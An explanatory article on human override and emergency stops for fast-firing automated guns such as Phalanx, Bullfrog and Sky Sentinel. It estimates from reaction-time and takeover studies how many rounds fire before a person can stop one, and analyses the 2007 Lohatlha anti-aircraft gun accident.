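# Human override and emergency stops for automated guns that fire faster than people can react

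## How automated guns work and where a person can step in

An automated gun can detect, track and fire at targets without a person approving each burst, once its crew has switched it to automatic. Navies and armies use them against things that arrive too fast for a person to aim at: anti-ship missiles, rockets, mortar shells and, more recently, drones. The best known is Phalanx, an American six-barrelled 20 mm gun. It is a close-in weapon system, meaning a short-range gun or missile mount used as the last defence of a ship or base.

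Current versions of Phalanx fire 4,500 rounds a minute, or 75 a second, when firing continuously, according to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons. Suppose the gun opens fire on the wrong thing. Even if a sailor at the control panel notices, decides to stop it and presses the right button within two seconds, the gun will already have fired about 150 rounds. At that rate, a full magazine of 1,550 rounds lasts about 21 seconds.

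Guns such as Phalanx have to be fast because they defend ships against incoming missiles. After Egyptian missile boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with anti-ship missiles in October 1967, navies realised that they had little to stop a small, fast, low-flying weapon in its last few miles. Phalanx was one American response. It takes about three seconds to react to a new target, according to the naval history blog Naval Gazing. A crew would have trouble finding, identifying and aiming at a missile by hand that quickly, so most of what a person can usefully do to control the gun has to happen before it starts firing.

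### One engagement, step by step

A Phalanx engagement starts with the gun's own radar searching the sea and sky around the ship. The crew has the most choice at this stage, before there is a target. It can decide whether the gun is on, which mode it is in, and what speeds count as threatening. The main control panel is in the combat information centre, the room from which the crew fights the ship. A second panel near the gun is used for checks.

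The radar first detects a contact, and the software then tracks it by working out its course and speed. The operator can now judge the contact by comparing it with data from the ship's other radars, radio traffic and the friendly flights the ship expects. Phalanx does not use IFF ("identification, friend or foe"), the coded radio reply by which an aircraft shows that it is friendly, so information about who is flying nearby has to come from outside the gun.

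The software then evaluates the threat. According to NavWeaps, it checks whether the contact is closing on the ship, whether it could manoeuvre to hit the ship, and whether its speed falls between a set minimum and maximum. None of these tests identifies the contact, so a friendly jet flying towards the ship at a speed within the limits could pass all three. The operator can adjust the speed limits by hand and can override the gun if a contact looks wrong. If there are several contacts, the software also ranks them. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of 28 air defence systems, describes human operators as helping to assess and engage targets, but says the computer alone ranks them.

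To aim the gun, a second radar locks onto the target and the mount turns at about 115 degrees a second, fast enough to face the opposite way in a second and a half. Someone on deck could see the barrels move. Aiming is the last stage at which a person can stop the gun before it fires a round.

Then the gun fires. In automatic mode nobody presses anything, and from here on a person can only order a stop.

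The gun corrects its aim while it fires. The tracking radar follows both the target and the outgoing rounds, and the computer shifts the aim to close the gap between them, a technique called closed-loop spotting. NavWeaps says that the third round is usually on target. If so, that accuracy comes from the initial aim rather than correction, since the third round leaves the barrel less than three hundredths of a second after the first. A commenter on Naval Gazing's article suspects that the figure is optimistic. A person may see the tracer, and on the newest version an infrared picture, but has no part in these adjustments.

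The last step is deciding when to stop firing. The software counts a target as killed when it vanishes from the radar, or when it abruptly changes speed and direction, as a missile does when its airframe breaks up. The gun then turns to the next threat, or stops firing and goes back to searching. Because this rule only checks whether the target has been destroyed, it does not protect an aircraft targeted by mistake. A pause in firing does not mean the danger is over, because the gun is still in automatic mode and will fire at the next contact that passes its tests.

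Published distances differ a good deal, so estimates of how long the operator has to act also differ. The times below assume a missile flying straight at the ship at 300 metres a second, a little under the speed of sound.

| Event | Distance in NavWeaps | Time to impact | Distance in Naval Gazing | Time to impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 10 nautical miles | 62 seconds | 6,000 yards | 18 seconds |
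| Radar lock | 5 miles | about 30 seconds | 4,600 yards | 14 seconds |
| Opening fire | about 2 miles | 11–12 seconds | 2,000 yards | 6 seconds |

Part of the difference between the figures may come from the version of the gun. Naval Gazing's distances are for the original model, and the blog reports an estimate that a mid-1990s upgrade doubled the maximum gun range. An operator has about 50 seconds between detection and the first round on the more generous figures, and about 12 on the others. A missile flying twice as fast would halve both times, and one first detected close to the ship may leave only the three seconds the gun itself needs.

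### Standby, manual and automatic

In standby mode, the gun has power but will not engage. In manual mode, the operator authorises firing and manages the engagement. In automatic mode, the system detects targets and fires on them by itself, within parameters people set beforehand.

In manual mode, the gun stays silent if the operator is too distracted, unsure or slow to act. Once the crew switches to automatic, the same inaction lets it fire. The human decision therefore comes earlier, when there may be no contact on the screen. Hall (2015), in *5 weapons that don't need a human to pull the trigger*, notes that a person has to turn on a switch before Phalanx can choose what to attack and when.

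The modes can also overlap. The newest Phalanx lets an operator fire by hand at small boats while its search radar keeps scanning for missiles, which the gun can engage automatically. The operator is therefore supervising an automatic gun while also dealing with a boat.

Phalanx has gone wrong in all three modes. In May 1987, two Iraqi missiles hit the American frigate Stark and killed 37 sailors while its Phalanx was in standby. According to Naval Gazing, the crew had left it in standby because of the risk that it would attack something by accident. In June 1996, the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down an American A-6 jet that was towing a practice target. The radar had locked onto the jet, and NavWeaps reports that a review board found the gun was in manual control and the gunnery officer had given the order to fire too early. Both airmen ejected safely. In February 1991, the frigate Jarrett's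 Phalanx was in automatic mode when it fired at a cloud of chaff, the radar-reflecting material that ships release as a decoy. Four rounds hit the battleship Missouri, which had released the chaff. Manual control therefore does not rule out shooting the wrong aircraft, and keeping the gun off automatic to prevent accidents can leave a crew exposed to attack.

### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on autonomous weapons classify these arrangements by the human's place in a control loop. *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), a talk from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives the clearest definitions. With a human in the loop, the machine stops and waits for a person to take a positive action before it continues. With a human on the loop, it continues without waiting, but a person can intervene to stop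 it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene. Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, makes similar distinctions. Phalanx has a human in the loop in manual mode. In automatic mode it nominally has a human on the loop, but the human is out of the loop for any burst that ends before a stop order takes effect.

Bode and Watts draw the boundary differently. Using a five-level scale adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, they count a system as *on* the loop if it picks a target and then needs approval. They argue that at machine speed, approval becomes a veto with a time limit, a worry they support with cases such as the Patriot missile batteries that shot down friendly aircraft. That may well describe a hurried operator, but it blurs a difference in the machinery. If the operator freezes, a gun that needs approval does not fire, while a gun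 that only allows a veto does. CNAS's boundary is therefore more useful for the question of stopping a gun.

Official statements can also be unclear about what counts as human authorisation. In 2014 the British government named Phalanx as an exception to its rule that humans acquire the targets, but said a human must still authorise the release of weapons. If British crews ever used automatic mode, this can be true only if turning the mode on counts as authorisation.

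### The main kinds of automated gun

Naval close-in guns are the most common type. They include Phalanx, Goalkeeper, Russia's AK-630M and China's Type 730. Bode and Watts cite an estimate that more than 45 states operate about 2,000 shipborne close-in systems.

Land-based guns against rockets and mortar shells grew out of the naval ones. In 2004 the US Army asked for a way to defend its bases in Iraq, and Raytheon, which makes Phalanx, put the gun on a trailer with a generator. The Army calls it C-RAM, for "counter-rocket, artillery and mortar". C-RAM differs from the naval Phalanx mainly in its ammunition. At sea, Phalanx fires solid metal darts that drop harmlessly into the water if they miss. Over a town they would fall on houses, so C-RAM fires explosive rounds that destroy themselves when their tracer burns out.

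Twin 35 mm anti-aircraft guns are larger and older. Armies tow them into place and usually connect them to a separate fire-control radar, which can aim them automatically. A gun of this type killed nine soldiers in the 2007 accident at Lohatlha in South Africa. Vehicle active protection systems are smaller, and each guards a single tank or carrier. They detect an incoming rocket or missile and launch something at it a short distance from the hull. Many of them are not guns in the ordinary sense. In 2015, CNAS counted at least 30 countries with defences, on vehicles or elsewhere, that had a human-supervised automatic mode.

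Anti-drone turrets are the newest kind, and they are much cheaper. Bullfrog, from the American company Allen Control Systems, is a motorised mount for an ordinary M240 machine gun. Its software identifies a drone and aims "so a human can shoot" (Mathews, 2025). The US Marine Corps chose it in July 2026, and the Army and Navy already use it, according to Military Times' *US Marine Corps turns to AI-powered Bullfrog as drone threats expand* (2026). The gun fires up to 850 rounds a minute, or about 14 a second. TechSpot noticed that the company's footage shows the turret switching from objects in the air to targets on the ground, with no visible software protection against picking out people. If there is none, avoiding shooting people by mistake depends heavily on the person who gives the command to fire.

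Ukraine uses such turrets in combat. Its Sky Sentinel carries a heavy machine gun, typically the 12.7 mm M2 Browning. Radar data point the optics at the drone, and the software tracks it and calculates how far ahead to aim. By October 2026 these turrets were shooting down Russia's jet-powered drones around Kyiv. Published accounts leave it unclear whether a person or the software fires the gun. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's New AI-Powered Turret—Sky Sentinel—Is Already Shooting Down Russia's Fastest Drones* says the operator "simply monitors the system". The U.S. Army's *Sky Sentinel* (2026) describes a weapon that engages autonomously, while ITC.ua's *Hunter of «Shahed»* reports both that it opens fire automatically and that it needs human authorisation first. In Anews' *Ukraine says using AI robot guns to shoot down new Russian drones* (2026), an air force spokesman says that the turrets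 "eliminate the human factor". The Kyiv Independent's *New automatic gun turrets successfully down first Russian jet-powered drones* quotes him as saying on television that artificial intelligence "has eliminated human error", which is probably closer to what he meant.

Reporters who visited the operators give a more consistent picture. BBC News Ukraine toured the turrets and their underground command post in November 2026. According to its account, carried in Інше ТВ's *Як бойові лазери і приватні ППО закривають небо України від ворога (ФОТО)* (2026), the turret turns and aims by itself, and an operator tens of kilometres away confirms with one press of a button. Charter97 (2026), relaying the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, also reports that the operator confirms. A representative of the company that runs the turrets says in The Straits Times' *Private air defence takes off in Ukraine*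 that the air force alone chooses targets and decides to open fire. On this evidence, Sky Sentinel, as Kyiv uses it, has a human in the loop, and the software has taken over the aiming.

### Four controls that share the name "kill switch"

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, suggested in 2020 that Phalanx stays within meaningful human control. Its reasons, quoted by Bode and Watts, who disagree, included tight parameters and "an opportunity for a human override". People use "override" and "kill switch" loosely for at least four different controls, so how reassuring that opportunity is depends on which control is meant.

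Refusing a target is the narrowest override. The operator rejects one contact, and the gun keeps defending against everything else. To prevent any firing, the operator has to refuse within the veto window, the time between the gun signaling that it will fire and the first round. Refusing a target also requires the operator to know which contact is the wrong one.

Pausing temporarily disables the whole gun, for instance by switching it from automatic to standby. The operator doesn't have to work out which contact is friendly, and the crew can reactivate the gun quickly. Until they do, the ship or base is without the gun's protection, as Stark was.

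An emergency stop halts firing or motion at once, whatever the machine's software is doing, so that people can stop the machine when the software is at fault. CNAS points out that crews of today's supervised defences are close enough to physically disable a system if it ignores commands to stop. This is true on a ship, but an operator tens of kilometres from a turret in Kyiv cannot walk over and cut the power, so an emergency stop there has to work over a data link or depend on somebody near the gun.

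A preset limit is a restriction fixed before firing starts, and it works without anyone's attention. Software and mechanical stops keep Phalanx from firing into its own ship, and the speed limits in its threat tests work in a similar way. The size of a limit also matters. When an operator uses Phalanx against boats, the gun fires bursts of 50 rounds, with a pause after each to check whether the target is destroyed. At the full rate, each burst lasts two-thirds of a second, and the pause gives a person time to think. NavWeaps lists the gun's maximum burst as 1,000 rounds, which is more than 13 seconds of continuous fire.

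## How many rounds are fired before a person can stop the gun

When an automated gun fires at the wrong thing, the burst ends because the gun reaches a preset limit, runs out of ammunition or receives an order to stop. If the order comes from a person, a simple formula gives the number of rounds that leave the barrel first:

rounds fired = firing rate × (time to notice + time to recognise the fault + time to decide + time to act + time for the mechanism to stop)

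The sum in brackets is the stopping time. Noticing means registering an event, such as the gun opening fire. Recognising the fault means working out that the gun should not be firing, which takes longer because a gun shooting at a friendly jet sounds the same as one shooting at a missile. The person then decides what to do and reaches for the control. The last term is the time the signal takes to reach the gun plus the time the gun's mechanism takes to stop.

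Phalanx fires 75 rounds a second, so each tenth of a second of delay in stopping it means seven or eight more rounds. Slower guns fire fewer rounds in the same time. The table compares Phalanx with the Bullfrog anti-drone turret and a twin 35 mm anti-aircraft gun. The firing rate for the 35 mm gun comes from *Oerlikon Twin Gun GDF009 TREO*, a brochure for the current version from its maker, Rheinmetall.

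| Gun | Rounds per second | 0.25 seconds | 1 second | 2 seconds | 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | 75 | 19 | 75 | 150 | 375 |
| Twin 35 mm, both barrels | 18 | 5 | 18 | 37 | 92 |
| Bullfrog | 14 | 4 | 14 | 28 | 71 |

These figures assume continuous fire. If the gun is limited to short bursts, a burst can end before a person is able to stop it. An operator who needs two seconds can't interrupt one of Phalanx's 50-round bursts against boats, but can prevent the next one. A person can also start reacting before the gun fires. Phalanx takes about a second and a half to turn halfway round. If somebody on deck sees it start that turn towards a friendly aircraft and needs two seconds to stop it, it would fire about 33 rounds instead of 150. An operator at a console below decks can't see the barrels move, so doesn't get that extra time.

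### How long people take to react

An ordinary person can't react much faster than a quarter of a second. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, tested 1,469 adults in New Zealand. A bull's-eye appeared on a screen every one to two seconds, and they pressed a mouse button as soon as they saw it. They took 0.231 seconds on average, or 0.213 once the researchers subtracted the delays in the monitor and the mouse. Phalanx fires 16 rounds in 0.213 seconds. The researchers estimate that detecting the bull's-eye took about 0.13 seconds and moving the finger took the rest, so Phalanx would fire about ten rounds before the finger began to move.

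Those participants had nothing to decide. They had practised, their fingers were already on the button, and they knew that a signal would come within two seconds and that they should always press. Few people who supervise a gun are in that position, though a safety officer on a firing range who has been told to cut the power at the first sideways movement might come close.

Even a small decision more than doubles the reaction time. In *Age-related slowing of response selection and production* (2015), Woods, Wyma and colleagues had 1,466 adults press one button when they saw a blue P and another when they saw an orange P or an F of either colour. The average response took 0.55 seconds, long enough for Phalanx to fire 41 rounds. The youngest group, aged 18 to 24, needed a little under half a second, and people around 60 needed about 0.6 seconds. Responses to letters that shared the blue P's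 colour or shape took about a twentieth of a second longer than responses to a letter that shared neither.

The participants also pressed the wrong button 6.5% of the time, and those who made fewer errors tended to be slower. A gun supervisor who pressed wrongly would either stop the gun when it should be firing or fail to stop it when it shouldn't. Even half a second is optimistic for a crew, because telling a friendly jet from an attacking one on a radar display is much harder than telling a P from an F.

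### Drivers taking back control

The closest civilian case that researchers have measured at scale is a driver taking over from an automated car. Like the supervisor of a gun in automatic mode, the driver has been watching a machine do the work, or failing to watch it, and must suddenly understand a situation and act. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, with 4,556 participants, that measured the time from a warning, or from a dangerous event on the road, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. That time includes everything in the stopping-time formula except the time the mechanism takes.

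The average was 2.72 seconds, long enough for Phalanx to fire 204 rounds. In urgent situations, mostly those with a collision eight seconds away or less, the average fell to 2.25 seconds, or 169 rounds. Averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, almost long enough for Phalanx to empty its magazine.

Much of that spread reflects how much time the drivers had. The slowest result came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, so nobody needed to hurry. An earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite found the same pattern over shorter periods. Drivers with three seconds to take over did so in 1.14 seconds on average, and drivers with seven seconds took 3.04. So 2.72 seconds is not a fixed human limit. People can respond faster when they know they have to, and a gun crew that hears its gun open fire on a friendly aircraft would presumably know that.

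A fast response is not necessarily a good one, though. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, links shorter takeover times with harsher acceleration, more weaving within the lane and a moderate rise in crashes. It also associates urgent requests with 37% longer takeover times, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that urgency made drivers faster in all three of their analyses. The two reviews may define urgency differently.

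Some of the effects Zhang and colleagues measured are large when converted into rounds. The right-hand column below shows each difference multiplied by Phalanx's firing rate.

| Condition | Change in average takeover time | Phalanx rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 seconds slower | 100 more |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 seconds slower | 89 more |
| Second takeover rather than first | 1.00 second faster | 75 fewer |
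| Any warning rather than none | 0.58 seconds faster | 44 fewer |
| Sound rather than a visual warning alone | 1.41 seconds faster | 106 fewer |

The figures for closed eyes and for sound come from five studies or fewer, so they are less certain than the others. But the differences are big enough to matter. Anything that makes an operator look up from another task or rehearse a second time could prevent more rounds from being fired than a faster button would.

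### Where the comparison with a gun crew is weak

Gun crews have some advantages over these drivers. They train for the task, and the drivers were a second faster after one previous attempt. An operator at a control panel may have a hand close to the stop control, while a driver often has to put something down, find the wheel and move a foot to the pedal. Supervising is also the operator's job. In experiments, the average takeover time was 2.14 seconds with partial automation, where drivers had to watch the road throughout, and 2.80 seconds at higher levels of automation, where they could do other things.

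Other differences also make the driving figures too optimistic, and the lack of a warning is probably the most important. Takeover time is usually measured from the moment the car signals the driver to take over, a definition that *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* also discusses. Of the 520 averages that Zhang and colleagues collected, 486 came from conditions with such a signal. A gun that has picked the wrong target gives no warning, because its own tests detect no fault. *Simulating automated vehicle take-overs*, another review, lists silent failures, in which the automation fails without warning the driver, among the factors that significantly affect takeover time. There are fewer data on these failures. According to *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, researchers lack basic data on how drivers react when partial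 automation behaves incorrectly, particularly in bends and when the car brakes for no reason.

A warning can also come too late to use. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests in which two real cars alerted the driver about half a second before leaving the lane. People need roughly that long to choose between two buttons.

Drivers can usually see the danger through the windscreen, but a Phalanx operator sees only a contact on a display and needs outside information to know that it is friendly. An operator who doesn't already have that information when the gun fires won't be able to collect it in two or three seconds. Unnecessary braking is also usually harmless, whereas an operator who stops the gun unnecessarily may let a missile through, and knowing this is a reason to hesitate.

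Nearly all the driving studies used simulators, and only five used a real car. The participants knew they were in an experiment and could expect something to happen within the session, while a gun crew may go months without an incident. Averages also don't show how slow some responses are. In the driving data, conditions with longer average response times also had a much wider spread, and a safety case has to allow for the person who takes twice as long as the average.

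A trained operator who already suspects the contact and has a hand near the control probably takes about one second to react. An operator who is paying attention but does not expect a fault probably takes two to three seconds, and one who first has to work out what the gun is shooting at could easily take five. Phalanx would fire 75 to 375 rounds in one to five seconds, not counting any delay in the gun itself.

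### How much time an attack leaves

Time spent on human review also reduces the time a ship has to defend itself. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers two kilometres in 6.7 seconds, in which Phalanx could fire about 500 rounds. If a person takes 2.72 seconds to understand the situation and act, the missile flies 816 metres in that time and about four seconds remain. During a five-second pause for human review, it would fly 1,500 of the 2,000 metres. A missile flying at 600 metres a second would cover the full distance in 3.3 seconds, before the pause ended.

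This also limits a crew's ability to correct a wrong stop. Suppose an operator halts the gun with the missile at two kilometres, then realises the target was real. Realising this and reversing the order might take another 2.7 seconds, and Phalanx needs about three seconds to react to a new target. If the gun has to start from the beginning, it fires again about one second before the missile arrives. The crew therefore has time for one decision during the last two kilometres, but probably not two.

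### Damage potential

Counting rounds gives only a rough idea of the harm. A Phalanx that fires 150 rounds over empty sea may hurt nobody, while a much shorter burst on a crowded firing range can kill many people. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report for CNAS, has a term that covers both parts of the problem. Damage potential is the amount of damage that a failing autonomous system could do before a person is able to correct it. Roughly:

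damage potential = hazard × time from failure to correction

Hazard depends on what the machine does and where it does it. In Scharre's example, a self-driving car is less hazardous on a closed track than in a crowded street. For weapons, Scharre also includes how quickly the weapon moves from one engagement to the next, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can reach. Scharre gives the relationship in words, so the multiplication sign is a simplification. A crew can reduce the damage by shortening the time to correction or by putting the gun where a few seconds of wrong firing would hit nothing.

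How long a fault can do damage depends on the type of human control. With a human in the loop, the damage is limited to one task before somebody has to approve the next, while with a human on the loop it continues until the person has understood the fault and intervened. Scharre argues that a person on the loop often can't prevent the failure but can keep it from continuing. How much protection this gives depends on speed. A steering wheel adds real protection in a slow automated car with an attentive driver, but Scharre calls it "merely the illusion of control" in dense traffic at motorway speed when the driver is looking elsewhere.

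By that standard, human supervision of a Phalanx in automatic mode has limited value. A person who needs two seconds to stop the gun can prevent about 1,400 of the 1,550 rounds in the magazine from being fired, which could matter a great deal to a town under stray fire from a C-RAM. But if the gun's aim was good, that person would be too late to save an aircraft targeted by the first 150 rounds.

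Scharre also asks militaries to add up the damage that all weapons of the same type could do, because identical software will have identical flaws. Mechanical parts can share a flaw too, as the South African army discovered in 2007.

### The Lohatlha accident

On 12 October 2007, a twin 35 mm anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers during an exercise at the army's Combat Training Centre at Lohatlha, in the Northern Cape. The most detailed official account is defence minister Mosiuoa Lekota's statement in the National Assembly four days later (2007).

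Eight guns stood in a row, 20 metres apart, all pointing north at ground targets 1,500 to 2,000 metres away. The battery operating them took over on 12 October, its first day with live ammunition. Another battery had done the same exercise two days earlier, firing 500 to 800 rounds from each gun without an accident.

The gun at the far right of the row had a stoppage soon after firing began. Technicians repaired it while the other seven guns kept firing, which the minister described as normal drill. When the repaired gun resumed firing, it swung all the way to the left, so that its barrels pointed along the row. One barrel then fired a burst of 15 to 20 rounds. The burst hit the neighbouring gun first and killed or injured people at every gun beyond it. Most of the survivors' serious wounds were to their right arms or legs, which faced the gun.

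On 14 October, the Department of Defence's *Defence on accident during operation Seboka* (2007) put the number of injured at 14. Two days later, the minister put it at 15. His list includes the gunner of the faulty gun, who was being treated for trauma in the sickbay, which may explain the difference.

The gun could fire in two modes. In electric mode, a computer kept the barrels inside boundaries the crew had set in advance. In manual mode, the crew aimed the gun and clamped the barrels so they could not move sideways. The crews had set all eight guns to manual that day, so the computer was not enforcing any boundaries and the clamp was supposed to hold the gun on its target. Because no software was selecting targets, Lohatlha is evidence of how fast a gun can do harm when something breaks, not of a machine mistaking soldiers for an enemy.

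### What the inquiry found

Some people nevertheless suspected the computer early on. Richard Young, an electronics engineer who ran a defence company, told the technology news site ITWeb that he could not believe the fault was purely mechanical. His company had worked on two upgrade programmes for South African air defence in the mid-1990s, and he said he had seen a gun go out of control several times during firing trials. The testers had put steel poles on either side of the gun, with a rope between them, to stop it swinging, but it knocked the poles down.

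The military board of inquiry and the police both rejected the software theory. In January 2008, Lekota announced that the board had traced the accident to gun number 124, where the connection between a selector lever and the traverse gearbox, which turns the gun from side to side, had broken. Judging by its name, this "hand-motor actuator selector" switches the gun's traverse between a hand crank and a motor, so a break there could plausibly let the mount move when the crew had set it to stay still.

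*Lekota: Lohatla deaths were an accident* (Semono, 2008) reports that the army had 48 guns of this type and that the board found sheared pins in ten of them. A pin had already failed on a similar gun in another country, but the manufacturer had not told South Africa or supplied instructions for fixing the problem. The army withdrew the guns while the inquiry finished its work, and the board recommended a redesign and new acceptance tests. The sheared pins were a mechanical version of the shared flaw that Scharre worries about in software.

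Young did not accept the finding of no negligence or the idea that a broken pin fully explained what happened. In *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008), he says the information available to him suggested that the end-stops were missing. End-stops are fixed limits on how far a gun can turn, and he says they would have halted the swing and cut the mount's electrical and hydraulic power. According to both investigations, Young had been wrong about the software. But his point about end-stops does not depend on a software fault, because a stop works the same way whether a computer or a broken pin makes the gun swing.

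In Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha report*, Pieter Groenewald, an opposition MP, similarly asks what had happened to the static safety pins that the gun also had to restrict its firing area. The full inquiry report might contain the answer, but a ministry spokesman told the Mail & Guardian, in *Row brews over Lohatla shooting report* (2008), that the government was unlikely to release all of it. A soldiers' union wanted independent experts to check all similar weapons. It told the Sowetan, in *Doubts over weapons safety* (2007), that the police finding of a mechanical fault confirmed its earlier concerns about the guns' age and maintenance.

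### Checking the accounts against the firing rate

Published accounts disagree about how many rounds the gun fired and how long it took. Whether anybody could have stopped it depends on which account is right. The accounts can be checked against the gun's cyclic rate. Rheinmetall gives 550 rounds a minute for each barrel of the current version, and the first newspaper report of the accident also gives 550 a minute. That is 9.2 rounds a second from one barrel, or 18.3 from both.

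| Account | Rounds | Stated duration | Duration at the cyclic rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minister's speech, National Assembly | 15–20 from one barrel | one-eighth of a second | 1.6–2.2 seconds |
| Minister's written statement | 15–20 from one barrel | under a second | 1.6–2.2 seconds |
| Engelbrecht | 8 | 2 seconds | 0.9 seconds from one barrel |
| First-day newspaper report | about 500 from both barrels | not given | 27 seconds |

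The gun cannot have fired 15 to 20 rounds in an eighth of a second, as the minister said in his speech. That would take a rate of at least 7,200 rounds a minute, well above that of Phalanx. One of these barrels fires one round in that time, or two at most. The written version of the speech, Lekota (2007), *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*, gives the time as "under a second", which is still too short for one barrel. Both barrels together fire 18 rounds in a second, which would nearly fit, but the written version also specifies one barrel.

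The figure of an eighth of a second may originally have been the time a shell took to cross the row of guns. The row was 140 metres long, and a standard shell from the current version of the gun leaves the barrel at 1,175 metres a second, so it would cross the row in about 0.12 seconds. This origin is only a guess, but the short flight time means that nobody further down the row had time to take cover from a shell already in the air.

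Eight shells in two seconds is less than half the cyclic rate, but the figure makes sense if the two seconds include the swing. The current version of the gun turns at 115 degrees a second, so a 90-degree swing takes about 0.8 seconds. Firing eight rounds from one barrel takes another 0.9 seconds, for a total of about 1.7 seconds. The broken gun may have turned faster or slower than a working one does under power.

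*9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007), written within a day of the accident, is the hardest report to believe. It describes a gun spinning through a full circle and emptying two 250-round magazines while an officer tried and failed to shut it down. The official account supports neither the full circle nor the empty magazines. At 18.3 rounds a second, firing 500 rounds would take 27 seconds. The minister later said that a magazine holds 137 rounds, so two magazines would hold 274 rounds and last 15 seconds. The article also reports five guns in the firing position, not eight.

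### What each version means for a human stop

If the burst really lasted an eighth of a second, nobody could have cut it short, because even people waiting for a signal with a finger on the button need more than 0.2 seconds to press it. A person could have helped only by reacting to the swing before the firing started.

In the most likely version, one barrel fired 15 to 20 rounds at the normal rate, and the last round came 2.4 to 3 seconds after the first wrong movement, including 0.8 seconds for the swing. A person who reacted in 2.25 seconds, the average for drivers in an urgent situation, would have acted after about 13 rounds and prevented between two and seven. A safety officer with a hand on a cut-off switch, and the 0.55-second response of the two-button experiment, would have acted while the barrels were still turning. If the power had dropped at once, the gun might not have reached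 the neighbouring crew. But to react that quickly, an officer watching eight guns on a noisy range would have had to be looking at the right one.

If the gun swung and fired eight rounds within two seconds, a person reacting as fast as the average driver would respond after the last shot. Stopping a smaller burst prevents less harm, but eight rounds would still have been enough to kill nine people if each shell killed or injured three on average. None of these accounts includes what ended the burst. The minister did not say whether the gunner released the trigger, someone cut the power or the gun stopped by itself.

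If the burst had lasted 15 or 27 seconds, even a slow and badly surprised person would have had time to find a switch, so the deaths would point to a stop control that was missing, out of reach or not working. Hosken and colleagues blamed such a failure, writing that the officer could not shut the gun down because a "computer gremlin had taken over". The inquiry's findings make that explanation unlikely, but a gun can still keep firing after a person presses the right button in time.

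## What happens between the stop button and the last round

Pressing a stop button changes the state of an electrical circuit. A wire or radio link carries that change to the gun, where it has to shut off the mechanisms that ignite the rounds, feed them in and turn the barrels, as well as the motors that aim the gun. In a well-designed gun this takes a few tenths of a second at most, compared with the two or three seconds a surprised person needs to react. A failure along the way can do much more harm than the normal shutdown delay, because the gun may keep firing until its magazine is empty.

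### From the button to the gun

A safety-minded designer makes the stop button break a circuit instead of completing one. The gun can fire only while current flows, so a cut wire or a dead battery has the same effect as pressing the button. Chemical plants commonly move towards a safe state in the same way when their automatic shutdown systems lose power or signal, as Perez (2026) explains in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines. The drawback is that a splinter through the cable can stop the gun in the middle of an attack. If the button has to complete a circuit, the same splinter disables the button while the gun keeps firing, and nobody finds out until they press it.

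A wiring fault can also produce a false command to fire. Reed's *M197 Weapon Command/Control System*, a presentation from the US Naval Surface Warfare Center, describes how designers dealt with this on a 20 mm helicopter gun. The system checks its command wires for short circuits, since a wire touching a power line could look like a pulled trigger. A "continuity loop" runs through the system, and any faulty component can break the loop, which stops the crew from arming the gun. The designers also ruled out microcontrollers and embedded software, and instead used pairs of logic chips. The system reports a fault if the outputs of the two chips in a pair differ.

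A radio link adds delay and more ways to fail. *Design and Implementation of a Wireless Kill-Switch System* (Marshall and Everson, 2019) describes a kill switch that the US Army Research Laboratory built for test drones. Each drone carried a separate receiver, with its own battery, that could cut power to the flight controller even if the controller had failed. The ground station read its switches 6.67 times a second, so a stop order could wait up to 0.15 seconds before going out, during which Phalanx would fire 11 rounds.

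In a ground test, a drone's flight controller lost power a fraction of a second after the operator flipped the kill switch, but the rotors kept turning for about 2.5 seconds. The motors' speed controllers had their own power supply, which the switch did not cut. The engineers thought the delay was probably acceptable for a drone. A Phalanx with the same delay would fire about 188 rounds after receiving the stop order.

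The link also dropped out several times, for up to a few seconds, when Marshall and Everson moved a receiver as far as 664 metres away. Adjusting the aerial fixed this. The radios had also crashed when too many messages arrived at once, and had to be restarted. Shortening each message to a single byte reduced the risk. A cable would avoid both problems, but running one to a turret tens of kilometres away, like those around Kyiv, is harder.

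### From the firing circuit to the barrels

Phalanx uses the M61A1 cannon, which General Dynamics' *20mm Gatling Gun* (2025) describes as externally powered. A separate drive, rather than the force of its own shots, keeps it turning. On Phalanx that drive is pneumatic, while electric motors aim the mount, according to General Dynamics' *Phalanx Close In Weapon System* (2024). The gun ignites each round electrically, with a voltage that a contact passes through the firing pin as the barrel reaches the firing position. Cutting power to the mount's motors alone would leave the gun able to fire, so a complete stop also has to shut off the firing voltage and the compressed air.

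Removing the firing voltage is the fastest way to stop the shooting. The barrels keep turning for a moment, but no new round ignites. A relay typically opens in about a hundredth of a second, so Phalanx would fire one more round at most.

The gun takes longer to stop firing if the drive is shut off while the firing voltage stays on. *MIL-DTL-45500/1A*, an American military specification for the M61 and M61A1, allows up to 0.4 seconds for the gun to come to a complete stop from a steady 6,000 rounds a minute. If the barrels slow evenly, about 20 rounds pass through the firing position before they stop. From Phalanx's 4,500 rounds a minute, the same braking would take 0.3 seconds and about 11 rounds. If Phalanx needed the full 0.4 seconds, it would fire 15.

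The table converts these delays into rounds at Phalanx's rate of fire. The radio and power-supply figures come from the drone switch, so they show what can happen in such a system and don't describe any particular gun.

| Source of delay | Seconds | Phalanx rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Relay cutting the firing voltage | about 0.01 | 1 |
| Barrels slowing with the voltage still on | 0.3–0.4 | 11–15 |
| Radio waiting to read the switch | up to 0.15 | up to 11 |
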